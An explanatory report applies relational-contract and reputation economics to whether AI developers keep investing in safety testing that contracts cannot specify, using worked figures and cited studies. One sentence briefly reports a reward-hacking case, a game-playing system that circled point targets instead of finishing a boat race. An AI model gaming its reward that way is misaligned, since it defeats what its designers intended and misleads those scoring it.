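# Can repeated dealings and reputation keep AI developers investing in safety that no contract can specify?

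## What is a relational contract, and why can safety not be fully written down?

A relational contract is an agreement that the parties keep because each values the future of the relationship, not because a court would enforce it. Legal scholars and economists developed the idea to explain why suppliers, employers and business partners constantly make promises that no judge could enforce, and often keep them. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, make such promises too when they say they will test their systems for dangerous behavior and fix what they find. A developer's safety investment is the money, computing power, staff time and delay that this work takes, and outsiders can check only part of it. The question is whether the prospect of future business and the value of a good reputation can keep a developer investing when it could quietly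 spend less.

Suppose an insurer buys access to a developer's model to read insurance claims, and wants the developer to have tested the model thoroughly first. The insurer's lawyers can write the price and the hours of availability into the contract, but they can't easily define "thoroughly." It could mean 200 hours of trying to break the model or 20,000, by skilled or unskilled testers, and the next model may need a kind of test that nobody has invented yet.

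Two developers' standard terms illustrate how little of this is written down, since neither specifies how hard the company must look for dangerous behavior in a model. In Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, under which the maker of the Claude models sells to businesses, the company warrants only that it has the authority to sign and that signing breaks none of its own corporate rules. It otherwise provides the services "as is." Anthropic also disclaims any warranty arising from "course of dealing," meaning the way the two sides have treated each other so far. So if years of careful testing lead a customer to expect careful testing, the company has tried to keep that expectation from having legal force. The terms mostly limit damages to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, went a little further in the May 2025 version of its services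 agreement. It warranted that its services would match their documentation in all material respects, promised to comply with a set of security measures, and offered customers an independent auditor's report on its security once a year. It otherwise provided the services "as is," with a similar cap on damages.

### Seeing a thing and proving it

Both documents are formal contracts, agreements that a court can enforce because it can check whether each side kept them. (Both companies send disputes to an arbitrator, a kind of private judge, who also needs proof.) A court seldom forces anyone to do the promised work. *Past and Future Developments in the Economics of Relational Contracts* (Fahn, MacLeod and Muehlheusser, 2023) explains that the standard remedy is a payment equal to the harm that the breach did to the other side. A court therefore has to know what the parties promised, whether they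 did it and how much harm any breach did. It can easily check whether a delivery date was met, but if the promise is to do something "thoroughly", it can't establish exactly what was promised.

In *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) explain that the parties to a formal contract must specify its terms in advance, in a form that a third party can verify afterwards. A relational contract can rest on outcomes that only the two parties see, or that would cost too much to specify beforehand. An outcome is *observable* if the other party can see it, and *verifiable* if a court could also establish it. Fahn and colleagues give the example of a security guard asleep on the job. The employer can't make legally enforceable pay depend on what it sees if no third party can confirm it, but it can still dismiss the guard.

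Safety investment ranges from work that can be proved to work that can't be observed. A court could check some of it, such as whether the developer published a report it promised or holds a security certificate. Anthropic, for instance, offers customers SOC 2 Type II reports, in which an outside auditor assesses whether a firm's security controls worked over a period of months. A customer could make such a report a condition of the deal.

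Insiders or partners can see other safety work but could never prove to a judge what they saw. An engineer may know that the best testers left the team before a launch and that those who stayed made little real effort. An outside specialist with early access to a model may correctly conclude that the developer didn't take the findings seriously.

Outsiders cannot see some safety work at all, especially how hard a team looked for flaws. Suppose one team searches for three months with its best people and finds nothing, while another searches half-heartedly for a week and finds nothing. Both can truthfully report that they found no serious problem, even though their models are not equally safe. The problem is milder in Baker and colleagues' theory, where only the supplier sees its own actions but the buyer sees how good the product turned out to be. A buyer of an AI model may not see even that,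 since a dangerous flaw can go unnoticed long after delivery. Skimping, which means secretly spending less on safety than promised or expected, is easiest when outsiders can see neither the work nor its results.

A customer can make some hidden effort visible, for example by requiring a log of testing hours. But hours are only indirect evidence of diligence, and a developer that must report them will log them whether or not it tests carefully.

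### Why the gaps stay open

Economists call a contract complete if it settles what each side must do and what each side gets in every situation that could arise. In practice, nobody manages to write one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects the reasons, the simplest of which is that people fail to foresee things. Its example is a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which looks complete until a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. With AI models, surprises are close to routine. A contract signed in January can list tests for every danger known at the time, but the model released in June may be able to do something the list didn't cover.

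Even when the parties know roughly what they want, it is also hard to describe in a contract. *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities* (Gibbons and Henderson, 2012) gives examples from inside firms. Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer, pays bonuses that its workers and managers consider fair, yet no manual can define a fair bonus for a particular worker in a particular year. Toyota asks its line workers to become active problem solvers but can't tell them in advance which problems they will find. Safety testers are asked to do much the same thing. Writing a longer contract doesn't solve the problem either. Baker and colleagues mention a 1,700-page contract between General Motors and the United Auto Workers union that still had important gaps, which informal agreements covered.

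Enforcers also can't verify some kinds of effort at reasonable cost, such as whether a guard stayed awake or a search was half-hearted. Better drafting doesn't solve this problem. A contract can easily require "best efforts to find dangerous behavior," but it is very hard to prove that a developer has broken that clause.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that parties may deliberately leave a contract incomplete because they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate then. This seems sensible for safety testing, since a fixed list of tests could tie a developer to outdated risks. But until they renegotiate, the customer has to rely on the developer's goodwill.

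A vague promise can also be misunderstood, even when both sides are honest. Gibbons and Henderson separate credibility (whether others will believe the promise) from clarity (whether they will understand it), and they suspect that the worst trouble comes when the two problems mix. If a developer promises to test a model thoroughly and releases it after two weeks, a customer who expected two months may be unable to tell whether the developer cheated or just understood "thoroughly" differently. A developer that did cheat has good reason to claim it was a misunderstanding.

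In economics, a principal is someone who wants a task done and an agent is whoever does it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat the AI system as the agent and its human designer as the principal. The counterpart of the contract is the reward function, which scores each of the system's actions, and designers leave gaps in reward functions for much the same reasons that lawyers leave gaps in contracts. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points scored in a boat-racing game, and the system circled the targets that gave points and never finished the race. In this report, the agent is the company. A system and its designer share a goal in principle, and their aims diverge when the designer specifies that goal badly, but a company has interests of its own from the start. Economists developed contract theory for that case.

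### What businesses do instead

Businesses mostly trade without quarrelling, even though their contracts are full of gaps. *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (Macaulay, 1963) provides the classic evidence, from interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. Big one-off deals had detailed contracts. For the sale of the Empire State Building, more than 100 attorneys produced a 400-page contract. In everyday trade, a buyer would send an order with its own conditions printed on the back, the seller would reply with a form carrying other conditions, and nobody would reconcile the two. One large packaging manufacturer checked samples of its orders from four years in the 1950s. In 60 to 75 percent of them, depending on the year, the two sides had agreed no terms or formed no binding contract. This exposed the firm to losses, because it printed its packaging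 with the customer's design and could not salvage it if a sale fell through.

Firms handled disputes the same way. Buyers expected to be able to cancel an order by paying the seller's main expenses, and sellers accepted this, though the law also entitled them to their lost profit. One purchasing agent said, "One doesn't run to lawyers if he wants to stay in business." Of the 12 purchasing agents Macaulay asked, only five had ever been in a contract dispute where both sides brought lawyers to the negotiation.

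This evidence comes from interviews in one part of American manufacturing, and Macaulay warned that the error from sampling bias might be considerable. Matthew Braham later criticized the study for lacking a sample and statistics. Macaulay replied that Braham had misunderstood the argument and that many researchers had since found something similar in very different places. His reply appears in the *Stone Soup Mini-Course*, a series on the dispute-resolution blog Indisputably.

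Macaulay's finding clearly doesn't carry over to AI safety in one respect. Part of his explanation was that honest disagreement about quality was rare, because products were standardized or engineers had written specifications, and the buyer could usually test what arrived. An insurer can't test a model for every flaw its developer might have missed. Macaulay also thought that firms would want detailed, enforceable contracts where a failure could do great damage, as when airlines buy aircraft. The stakes in AI safety are similar, but a model is much harder to specify than an aircraft, so the parties have a strong reason to want a formal contract but would struggle to write one.

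*Scaffolding*, Hadfield and Bozovic's follow-up to Macaulay's study, fits AI better. They interviewed 30 California businesses about how they handled an important outside relationship. Twelve did not consider themselves innovative, and they talked much as Macaulay's manufacturers had. The other 18 described relationships that mattered to their innovation, and many of these firms drafted careful contracts with lawyers and often referred back to the contracts. Yet they too saw no realistic prospect of going to court, and relied instead on reputation and the threat of ending the relationship. Hadfield and Bozovic propose that where a product is new, no industry custom settles what counts as good work, so the contract gives both sides a common standard for recognizing a breach. The sample is small and the firms classified themselves, so this is a hypothesis with some support. If it holds, our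 insurer would benefit from a written testing plan even if the plan never reached a court, because the insurer could use departures from it to decide when to end the relationship.

### One partner or a whole market

The strength of a threat to walk away depends on a few quantities, including what economists call the *temptation* and the *rent*. The temptation is what a party gains at once by breaking its promise. For a developer that skips a month of testing, it is the saved wages and computing time plus the sales from launching a month early. The rent is the extra yearly profit a firm earns because it is trusted. If insurers pay more for a model from a developer they believe to be careful, the extra profit is rent. Malcomson's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2010) stresses that a supplier has a reason to please the buyer only if it expects a real profit from carrying on, since a supplier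 that only breaks even on a customer loses nothing when the customer leaves.

The *outside option* is what a party would earn if the relationship ended. A developer that is short of computing capacity and has other buyers waiting can resell the insurer's share tomorrow, so it would lose little if the insurer left. The *discount factor*, written δ, is the value today of one dollar received next year. At δ = 0.9, that dollar is worth 90 cents now. A low δ means impatience, which can come from instability as well as temperament. A firm that doubts it will still be dealing with the same customer next year has little reason to care what that customer will think. A promise is *self-enforcing* when each side prefers to keep it, which happens, roughly, when the future rent it would lose by breaking the promise is worth more today than the temptation.

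Macaulay noticed that a firm worries about two audiences, its partner in the current deal and everybody else it might deal with. Some industrial buyers in his study sent their suppliers report cards, and a D or an F went to the supplier's top management. This is a relational contract between two firms, because the buyer knows what it expected, has seen what it got, and can take its next order elsewhere. Purchasing agents also gossiped at trade association meetings and in country clubs, so companies that had never bought from a supplier heard about its failings. *Reputation* in this sense is what the market believes about a firm's quality or conduct, based on what the market has seen.

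For an AI developer with many customers, the gap between the two is wide. Anthropic's terms let a business customer leave at any time by giving notice, so the insurer can easily carry out its threat. But the threat is small, because the insurer is one account among many. It grows only if other customers hear why the insurer left, believe it and act on it, and if the failing was a half-hearted search for flaws, the insurer itself may never find out. Employees, investors, governments and rival developers also deal with the developer year after year and might hold it to its word, but they differ a good deal in what they can see and what they can do about it.

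## When does an unwritten promise enforce itself?

Simple arithmetic shows how much rent it takes to make a promise self-enforcing. Suppose a developer's reputation for careful testing brings in a rent of R dollars a year, after the cost of the testing. By skimping on testing this year, it could save c dollars. Customers wouldn't find out until the end of the year, so they would keep paying the higher price until then. The developer would lose the rent from next year on.

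If the developer keeps its promise every year, its rents are worth R for this year, δR for next year, δ²R for the year after, and so on. If it skimps, it gets R + c this year and nothing extra afterwards. It collects this year's R either way, so it only has to compare c with the lost future rents:

S = δR + δ²R + δ³R + …

Multiplying every term by δ gives the same series without its first term, so δS = S − δR, and therefore S = δR/(1 − δ). The developer keeps its promise if

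c ≤ δR/(1 − δ).

As long as R, c and δ stay the same, the developer faces the same comparison every year, so if skimping isn't worthwhile now, it won't be later either.

Suppose, using fictional figures, that skimping saves $400 million this year, the rent is $300 million a year, and δ is 0.9. Then δ/(1 − δ) is 9, and the developer stands to lose 9 × $300 million, or $2.7 billion. That is almost seven times the temptation, so the promise holds. With the other two numbers unchanged, it would fail only if δ fell below 0.571. A developer that looked only one year ahead would skimp, because one year's rent is smaller than the temptation.

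Gibbons and Henderson derive the same condition with an interest rate r in place of δ. A dollar every year, starting next year, is worth 1/r dollars today, so the promise holds if r is below R/c, which is 75 percent in the example. A δ of 0.9 corresponds to an interest rate of about 11 percent. Like δ, their r reflects instability, so it can be high even when a firm can borrow at a low rate.

The evidence they review mostly points in the direction the formula predicts. In a laboratory experiment by Dal Bó, pairs of people repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or cheat each other, and they cooperated more when the game was more likely to continue. Guriev and colleagues studied governments that had let foreign companies own oil assets. They counted 98 nationalizations in 42 countries between 1960 and 2006, and found that a government was more likely to seize the assets when oil prices were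 high, which is when it had the most to gain. These findings support the direction of each effect, but they can't show whether a particular AI developer is above or below the line.

### Why a trusted firm must earn more than its costs

In ordinary competition there may be no rent to lose, because rivals bid the price down until it just covers costs, including a normal return on capital. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, analyzed how this affects a promise of quality that no court enforces. The mathematics of repeated games was two decades old by then, according to Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, and Klein and Leffler were among the first to apply it to repeat purchases.

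The model assumes conditions that favor reputation. Customers talk to each other at no cost, so a firm that cheats one buyer loses all of them in the next period. Nobody forgets, and the firm can't return under a new name. Yet at the competitive price, firms always cheat. A firm that only breaks even has no future profit to lose, so it may as well sell shoddy goods once at the price of good ones. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for any quality they can't check before buying. High-quality goods then disappear from the market, even if buyers would have paid what they cost to make.

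In the running example, this is the case where R is zero, and the developer would skimp to save a single dollar. With δ at 0.9, it needs a rent of at least $44 million a year to resist a temptation of $400 million. Klein and Leffler describe the price premium that provides this rent as "protection money" that consumers pay for honest dealing. The premium has to be larger when the promised quality or the interest rate is higher, and it can be smaller when buyers can check more before they buy. An insurer that can run its own serious tests before signing therefore needs to pay a smaller premium. A later section covers how new competitors affect the rent.

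A higher price also makes cheating more profitable, because the cheat collects the premium too and can expand its sales until it is caught. Klein and Leffler show that a large enough premium still works unless the cheat can expand enormously. At an interest rate of 5 percent, its extra output would have to exceed 20 times what the honest firm would have sold, which few manufacturers could achieve. But the mechanism can fail for goods whose extra units cost almost nothing to produce. Their example is money, which governments usually supply. Extra copies of software also cost very little. Each extra customer of an AI model does use computing power, which limits how far a developer could expand before anyone noticed it was skimping, but that limit would loosen if models became much cheaper to run.

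### Spending that works as a bond

If trusted firms earn rents, other firms will want to join them. In Klein and Leffler's model, new firms can't get in by charging less, because buyers who know the costs would conclude that a cheaper firm had too little to lose. Instead, firms compete by spending money up front on assets that have value only while the firm keeps its reputation, such as a logo, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one store. They do this until the spending equals the value of the future rents.

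Suppose our developer spends $2,700 million on establishing its name and then earns $300 million a year, starting next year. At δ = 0.9 it only breaks even over its whole life. But once it has spent the money, it would lose future rent worth $2,700 million if it skimped and customers found out. Klein and Leffler compare such spending to collateral.

Advertising can serve this purpose even if it has no content. Customers usually can't see a firm's costs, so they can't tell whether a high price reflects a comfortable margin or inefficiency. Heavy, visible spending on advertising shows them that the firm must expect to earn the money back from future sales. The spending doesn't directly make the firm behave better, because a rational firm ignores money it has already spent. On this account, the celebrity in a commercial need not have used the product, as long as viewers know the celebrity was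 expensive. As supporting evidence, Klein and Leffler mention that unbranded products had 7 percent of the market for regular aspirin but only 1 percent for children's aspirin, where parents presumably care more about assurance. That fits, though parents might also be easier to persuade.

An AI developer's spending is a good bond only to the extent that the developer can't recover it after losing its customers' trust. Computer chips are poor collateral because the developer could rent them to another company, while a reputation for careful work is much better. A harder problem is that heavy spending shows that a developer expects large future revenue, but not that the revenue depends on safety. If customers come for the most capable model and would stay after a safety failure, the developer can be very profitable and still have a small R.

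### Adding up both sides

In Klein and Leffler's model, customers can only buy or leave. Two parties who deal with each other directly can also reward good work with a bonus, which creates a second promise that someone might break. In *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment*, MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) studied this case for a firm and a worker whose performance both can observe but a court can't verify. The firm pays a legally enforceable wage and may add a bonus that the worker couldn't claim in court.

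The worker makes the effort if the bonus, plus the present value of the worker's future gains from the job, is at least the cost of the effort. The firm pays the bonus if the present value of its own future gains is at least as large as the bonus. When one adds the two conditions together, the bonus cancels out, and a single condition remains:

present value of both sides' future gains ≥ cost of performing.

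MacLeod and Malcomson proved that this is also sufficient, provided each side does at least as well as its outside option. Whenever the total is large enough, some bonus makes both promises worth keeping. How the two sides divide the gains affects the form of the contract but not how much effort it can support.

Suppose the developer in the example keeps only $30 million of the $300 million a year, instead of all of it, and one very large customer gets the other $270 million. The developer's own future gains are now worth 9 × $30 million, or $270 million, which is less than the $400 million temptation to break its promise. Together, though, the two still have $2,700 million to lose, and the customer can close the gap by promising to pay the developer $130 million at the end of each year in which it is satisfied with the testing. It would lower the basic fee by the same amount to keep the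 split unchanged. The customer will keep this promise because breaking it would lose it $2,430 million in future gains.

This works only if somebody can pay such a bonus. A developer that sells to thousands of customers at a list price gets no bonus for good testing, so only its own share of the gains deters it from skimping. The 1989 result fits a large, individually negotiated deal much better than a mass market.

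MacLeod and Malcomson also found that a legally enforceable deposit doesn't help. Suppose the developer gives the customer $400 million, which the customer keeps if the relationship ends. A court can't tell who was at fault, so the customer could end the relationship and keep the money. The deposit raises the developer's cost of leaving and lowers the customer's by the same amount, so their combined cost doesn't change. Spending on a brand avoids this problem because no customer collects the money when the developer's reputation is ruined.

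If the total is too small to support full performance, the parties may still sustain partial performance. In a retrospective with the same title as their original paper, MacLeod and Malcomson (2023) show that the best performance an unwritten agreement can support declines as δ falls. At δ = 0.5, our developer would have only $300 million to lose and would break a promise to spend $400 million on testing. It might keep a promise to spend $250 million if customers still paid nearly as much. Such a developer may therefore be fairly safe, but less safe than its customers would have been willing to pay for.

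Jonathan Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) extends the theory to work whose results depend partly on luck. In this model, both sides see the result, and the payment can depend on it. After an excellent year, the customer is tempted to withhold the promised bonus. After a terrible year, the developer may be tempted to refuse the promised penalty. The prospect of losing future dealings has to keep both sides to their promises, so Levin found that the gap between the best and worst promised payments can't exceed the relationship's present value to the two sides combined. In the example, that caps the gap at $2,700 million, even if the customer would like to give a stronger incentive.

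Levin also showed that the parties can often use the same plan every period, because they can reward and punish entirely through a payment at the end of the period, without changing future terms. MacLeod and Malcomson (2023) explain that, under some conditions, the best plan has two payments, a low one for results below a cutoff and a high one for results above it. The gap between the two is the largest permitted, which gives the strongest incentive available. This plan requires a result that both sides can see. The next section covers cases where effort is hidden and its results are hard to read.

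### What the condition takes for granted

The sum at the start of this section has no final year. Klein and Leffler point out that the argument fails if everyone knows which year will be the last. In that year the firm has no future sales to lose, so it cheats, and customers won't pay a premium. The firm then has no future rent to protect in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year back to the present. Trust can survive if customers know that the firm will end someday but not when.

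Fahn and colleagues note that since the 1950s, experimenters have seen people cooperate early even in games with a known end. The standard explanation, from Kreps and colleagues in 1982, is that even a selfish player does well to cooperate until close to the end if their partner might be someone who repays cooperation. So a known end date probably matters most shortly before it.

The developer must also expect the insurer to carry out the punishment. Suppose the insurer catches the developer skimping and threatens to leave for good, although the relationship is still worth a lot to both. The developer can apologize and propose a fresh start, and since the damage is already done, the insurer may do best to accept. A developer that expects this has little to fear from the threat. MacLeod and Malcomson's 2023 paper describes a solution that van Damme found for a simpler game in 1989 and Levin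 applied to relational contracts. The two sides keep working together, but on terms that give all the future gains to the injured one. The developer would keep selling carefully tested models, but at a price that left it no rent. It would lose as much as if the insurer had left, and the insurer would have good reason to enforce the punishment because it would receive those gains.

That solution depends on the parties being able to shift money between them without loss, which is easier for a large company than for a worker who can't afford a bad year. Economists still disagree about how to model renegotiation. The problem is milder for a customer in a competitive market. If another trustworthy developer offers something similar at the same price, the customer loses almost nothing by leaving. Rivals therefore make the threat to leave more credible, but too much price competition would destroy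 the rent that a developer stands to lose when customers leave.

Both sides must also agree on what counts as breaking the promise. Gibbons and Henderson describe what happened after Credit Suisse bought the investment bank First Boston. For two years the whole industry did badly, and First Boston's bankers got bonuses similar to those at rival firms. In the third year First Boston did better than before but worse than its rivals, and Credit Suisse paid bonuses that were also higher than before but below what rivals paid. The bankers thought the deal had been to match the market, while Credit Suisse thought it had been to pay for performance. Nobody had noticed the difference because both interpretations had implied similar bonuses until then. Many prominent bankers left. An AI developer could have the same problem, because "we test as carefully as anyone in the industry" and "we test as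 carefully as the risks require" may look like the same promise until the rest of the industry starts testing less.

Gibbons, Grieder and colleagues (2021), in *Building an Equilibrium*, studied such misunderstandings in an experiment. They paired buyers with sellers for a repeated trading game and warned them that the game would change partway through, without saying how. Before trading, each pair could write down a non-binding agreement. Pairs who wrote a broad principle, which could apply to many situations, tended to earn more after the change than pairs who wrote a narrow rule for the game they already knew. This was mainly because pairs with a broad principle were more often willing to do what their agreement prescribed. Some pairs never settled into a stable pattern in which each side did what the other expected.

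The experimenters then nudged other pairs toward writing principles, to test whether the principles themselves caused the better results. More pairs wrote them, and more pairs moved to the efficient quality right after the change. But some buyers paid less than the sellers expected, conflicts followed, and long-run earnings did not improve. Pairs who came up with a principle on their own may have understood each other better to begin with. This is a reason for caution about safety promises in broad language, because a developer can adopt the wording without the shared understanding, and the parties may agree that more testing is necessary but still disagree about who pays for it.

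Even with all of this in place, meeting the condition makes trust possible but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose customers expect every developer to skimp on safety. They pay nothing extra for promises of care, so R is zero and developers do skimp. A developer can't profit by investing in safety on its own if nobody will believe it, and a customer can't profit by paying for care it won't get. With the same temptation and the same δ, a trusting market and a distrustful one can both be stable. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) found the same for employment, where people won't enter a bargain if they don't believe the other side will keep its part, even when the bargain would benefit both.

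Theorists often assume that the parties will find the arrangement that is best for them jointly. Brandts and MacLeod tested something close to this in 1995 by recommending to people how to play a game. People followed the recommendation when it was stable, even when another stable way of playing would have paid everyone more. In complicated games with several stages, they often abandoned it.

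## Can reputation work when nobody sees the investment?

So far, customers in the example have always found out by the end of the year whether the developer skimped. Real customers would more likely see an incident, such as a model leaking private insurance claims, or see nothing at all, and either can happen whether or not the developer was careful. Such an incident is a *bad-news signal*, an event that is more likely when quality is low. Reputation can still work when customers have only these signals, but it takes more rent to support the same promise.

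Suppose the yearly probability of an incident is q = 0.05 if the developer invests and p if it skimps, and customers leave for good after any incident. Let V be the present value of all the rents of a developer that always invests. It earns R this year, and with probability 1 − q it starts next year with its customers' trust intact and the same prospects as before:

V = R + δ(1 − q)V, so V = R/(1 − δ(1 − q)).

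Skimping for one year saves c and raises the chance of losing those prospects from q to p. The developer therefore keeps its promise if

c ≤ δ(p − q)V.

With R at $300 million and δ at 0.9, V is about $2,069 million. If p is 0.25, the right side is about $372 million, which is less than the $400 million temptation, so the promise fails. If p is 0.30, the right side is about $466 million and the promise holds. This second version is *the noisy case*. In it, the developer stands to lose only about 16 percent more than it could save, whereas without noise it stood to lose almost seven times what it could save.

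The developer's incentive depends on p − q, which is how much skimping raises the chance of an incident that customers hear about. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examines 36 publicly verifiable AI incidents. In 19 of them, no monitoring alert went off, and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The collection can't include incidents that nobody discovered. If customers in the noisy case heard about only half of all incidents, p would fall to 0.15 and q to 0.025. The right side would then be about $276 million, and the developer would skimp.

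### Punishing careful developers

In the noisy case, a developer that invests every year still has a 40 percent chance of losing its customers within ten years. After an incident, customers who understood the developer's incentives would know that it had been careful and had bad luck. They have to leave anyway, because if they forgave every incident, the developer could skimp without losing them.

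Customers can be slightly lenient. To be deterred, the developer must expect an incident to cost it at least c/(p − q), which is $1,600 million in present value. Losing all its customers costs it about $1,862 million, so they could forgive roughly 19 percent of incidents at random. But even a careful developer has an incident in 5 percent of years. As long as customers judge each year separately, any punishment that brings its expected yearly loss below $80 million (5 percent of $1,600 million) would make skimping worthwhile.

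A better signal can reduce the loss. If careful developers had incidents in only 1 percent of years and careless ones still had them in 30 percent, the minimum loss would be about $14 million a year. This is one argument for outside audits. Society may lose less than the developer does, since an equally careful rival may gain the business.

Waiting longer before passing judgment can also reduce the waste. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) studies partners who see only imperfect signals of each other's effort. If they could observe effort perfectly, lowering the interest rate, letting them change their behavior more often and reporting results sooner would all have the same effect. With imperfect signals, a lower interest rate always makes cooperation easier, but when the rate is already low, the other two changes make it harder. Later reporting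 helps because one threatened punishment at the end of a long period can deter skimping throughout, and the partners can reserve it for a record so bad that careful work would hardly ever produce it.

In this theory, when partners can change their behavior very often, bad news can sustain cooperation but good news can't. Suppose the good news is that a developer finds a dangerous flaw before release and publishes the details, which happens in 50 percent of years if it invests and 10 percent if it skimps. The chance of a week without such news is 98.7 percent for a careful developer and 99.8 percent for a careless one, so customers who punished every quiet week would soon punish careful developers as well as careless ones. By contrast, an incident in a given week is about seven times as likely if the developer in the noisy case is skimping.

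### When only the customer knows its verdict

A large customer can withhold a bonus instead of leaving, but in the cases so far, both sides could see the result that the bonus depends on. Levin's 2003 paper also covers subjective performance, where the result is one side's private opinion. Suppose the insurer's specialists read the developer's test reports and judge how thorough the work was, but the developer can't tell what they think. The insurer will be tempted to call all work poor if that lets it keep the bonus.

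The insurer has a reason to lie unless a poor verdict costs it as much as it saves. In the previous section's example, future gains from the relationship were worth $2,430 million to the large customer and $270 million to the developer. Suppose that after a poor verdict the customer withholds a $360 million bonus and the relationship has a 14.8 percent chance of ending. The customer saves $360 million but loses an expected $360 million in future gains. The developer loses the bonus and an expected $40 million in future gains, which together equal its $400 million temptation.

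Specialists make mistakes, so some relationships end even though the developer worked hard and the customer judged honestly. Without those mistakes, a careful developer would never get a poor verdict, and the relationship would never end. Mistakes also weaken the incentive, so the stakes have to be higher than in this calculation.

Levin found that here too the best contract has just two levels of pay, even if the customer could grade the work more finely. Punishment destroys part of the relationship's value, so it is best saved for results that strongly suggest skimping. Careful testers produce slightly disappointing reports almost as often as careless ones do, so punishing those reports would destroy a lot of value without deterring much skimping.

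### When quality lasts

Customers in the noisy case behave oddly, because they leave a developer that they have every reason to think is careful. In the model in *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2010), they have a better reason to leave. Quality persists, so a failure today is evidence about the product they would buy tomorrow.

A firm sells a product whose quality is either high or low. Customers can't see the quality or how much the firm invests in it, only signals such as product failures. The firm's reputation, x, is the probability that customers assign to high quality. The price equals x, in units where a product known to be high quality is worth 1. Occasionally a shock makes the old quality obsolete, and λ (lambda) is the average number of shocks a year. The new quality is high if the firm is investing fully when the shock arrives, and low if it is investing nothing.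 For an AI developer, a shock might be a new generation of models that the old safety work doesn't cover.

Let V_H(x) be the value of a firm with reputation x whose product is in fact good, and V_L(x) the value of a firm with the same reputation whose product is bad. The difference, Δ(x) = V_H(x) − V_L(x), is what quality is worth to the firm. The firm invests when

c < λΔ(x).

Here c is the model's yearly cost of investing as a fraction of what a good product is worth, not the $400 million our developer could save by skimping. The right side is the rate at which shocks arrive, multiplied by what the firm gains if its product is good after a shock. Two firms with the same reputation charge the same price today, so higher quality raises profit only through the signals it produces later.

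Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn then compare two ways customers might learn. With perfect good news, only a good product can have a breakthrough, which raises the firm's reputation to 1. Firms with poor reputations gain the most from a breakthrough, so they invest, while firms with excellent reputations stop investing until their reputations decline. With perfect bad news, only a bad product can have a breakdown, which cuts the firm's reputation to 0. Firms that customers already trust have the most to lose, so they keep investing, while firms with poor reputations stop.

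A firm that has lost its reputation to a breakdown could still invest, and its product might become good after the next shock. But customers expect it not to invest, and under perfect bad news, the only sign of a good product is that it doesn't break down. Customers who are certain that a product is bad will attribute a year without breakdowns to luck. Investing would earn the firm nothing, so it stops, as customers expected. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn call this low-reputation region a "shirk-hole." A firm whose reputation is damaged but not destroyed can sometimes recover, if bad products break down so often that a period without breakdowns is convincing. An AI developer in the shirk-hole might continue to sell on capability or price, in which case the developer with the worst safety record would also have the least reason to improve.

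The model has some empirical support. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn cite a 2009 study of eBay by Cabral and Hortaçsu, which found that sellers who received negative feedback became more likely to receive more of it and to leave the site. This is consistent with sellers no longer trying once their record is spoiled, though sellers who were always careless would also get repeated complaints.

More information doesn't necessarily help. If good news becomes more frequent than bad news, and quality becomes obsolete quickly enough, investment can stop entirely. This is partly because firms fear disgrace less when a breakthrough can give them a second chance. Publicity for impressive safety work could therefore make a developer less afraid of an accident.

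Real incidents also happen to good products, so an incident does little damage to a nearly perfect reputation. Suppose an incident has a 5 percent chance with a good product and a 30 percent chance with a bad one. After an incident, customers who were 50 percent sure that the product was good will be only 14 percent sure, while those who were 99 percent sure will still be 94 percent sure. In Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model, a firm with a nearly perfect reputation therefore has an incentive to invest less in quality whenever no signal reveals bad quality for certain. The noisy case avoids this only by assuming that customers leave after any incident, whatever they believe about its cause.

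Failing firms may stop investing for a different reason. *A Reputational Theory of Firm Dynamics* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) lets the firm leave the market in a model where customers learn about quality from breakthroughs. If the firm doesn't know its own quality, it stops investing as it nears exit, because it would probably be gone before any improvement showed. A firm that knows its quality keeps investing until it exits, because it would see an improvement immediately and could decide to stay. AI developers know more about their models than customers do, but they can't be sure how safe the models are, so a struggling developer may be more like the firm that doesn't know its quality.

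### Why a good name wears off

People often think of a reputation as a belief about character. Customers may wonder whether a developer would never skimp on safety, or is an ordinary company that skimps when doing so is profitable. An ordinary developer can profit from this doubt by behaving like a principled one. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that it can't do so forever if customers see only noisy signals and its character never changes.

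Once customers are almost convinced that a developer is principled, one more signal hardly changes their minds. The developer can then cut a small amount of testing with almost no harm to its reputation, and it will want to do so repeatedly. Each cut makes incidents slightly more likely, and over a long enough period customers will recognize the pattern. If customers could see every action, the reputation could last, because the first cut would expose the developer at once. A follow-up by the same three economists, *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships*, extends the result to a long-lived customer that keeps its opinion private, as our insurer might.

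The proof concerns the very long run, and it doesn't rule out promises that ordinary companies have reason to keep. Customers who have learned that a developer is ordinary may still trust it if its future rent exceeds its temptation, as in the noisy case. But the extra trust that comes from hoping the developer is better than ordinary fades. Cripps and colleagues suggest that this kind of reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing the doubt about a firm's character. A change of leadership could do that for an AI developer, because customers would have to start judging the company again and the new leaders would have a reason to prove themselves.

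### Frequent failures and rare catastrophes

In all these models, customers can learn from failures, and AI has many small ones. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites counts of 149 documented AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. These totals are a poor measure of how careful developers are, because people also used AI much more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which examines the risk from an insurer's perspective, finds that incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses from a single incident appear to be rising. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that collecting reports doesn't by itself teach anyone anything, and that methods for analyzing them are still at an early stage.

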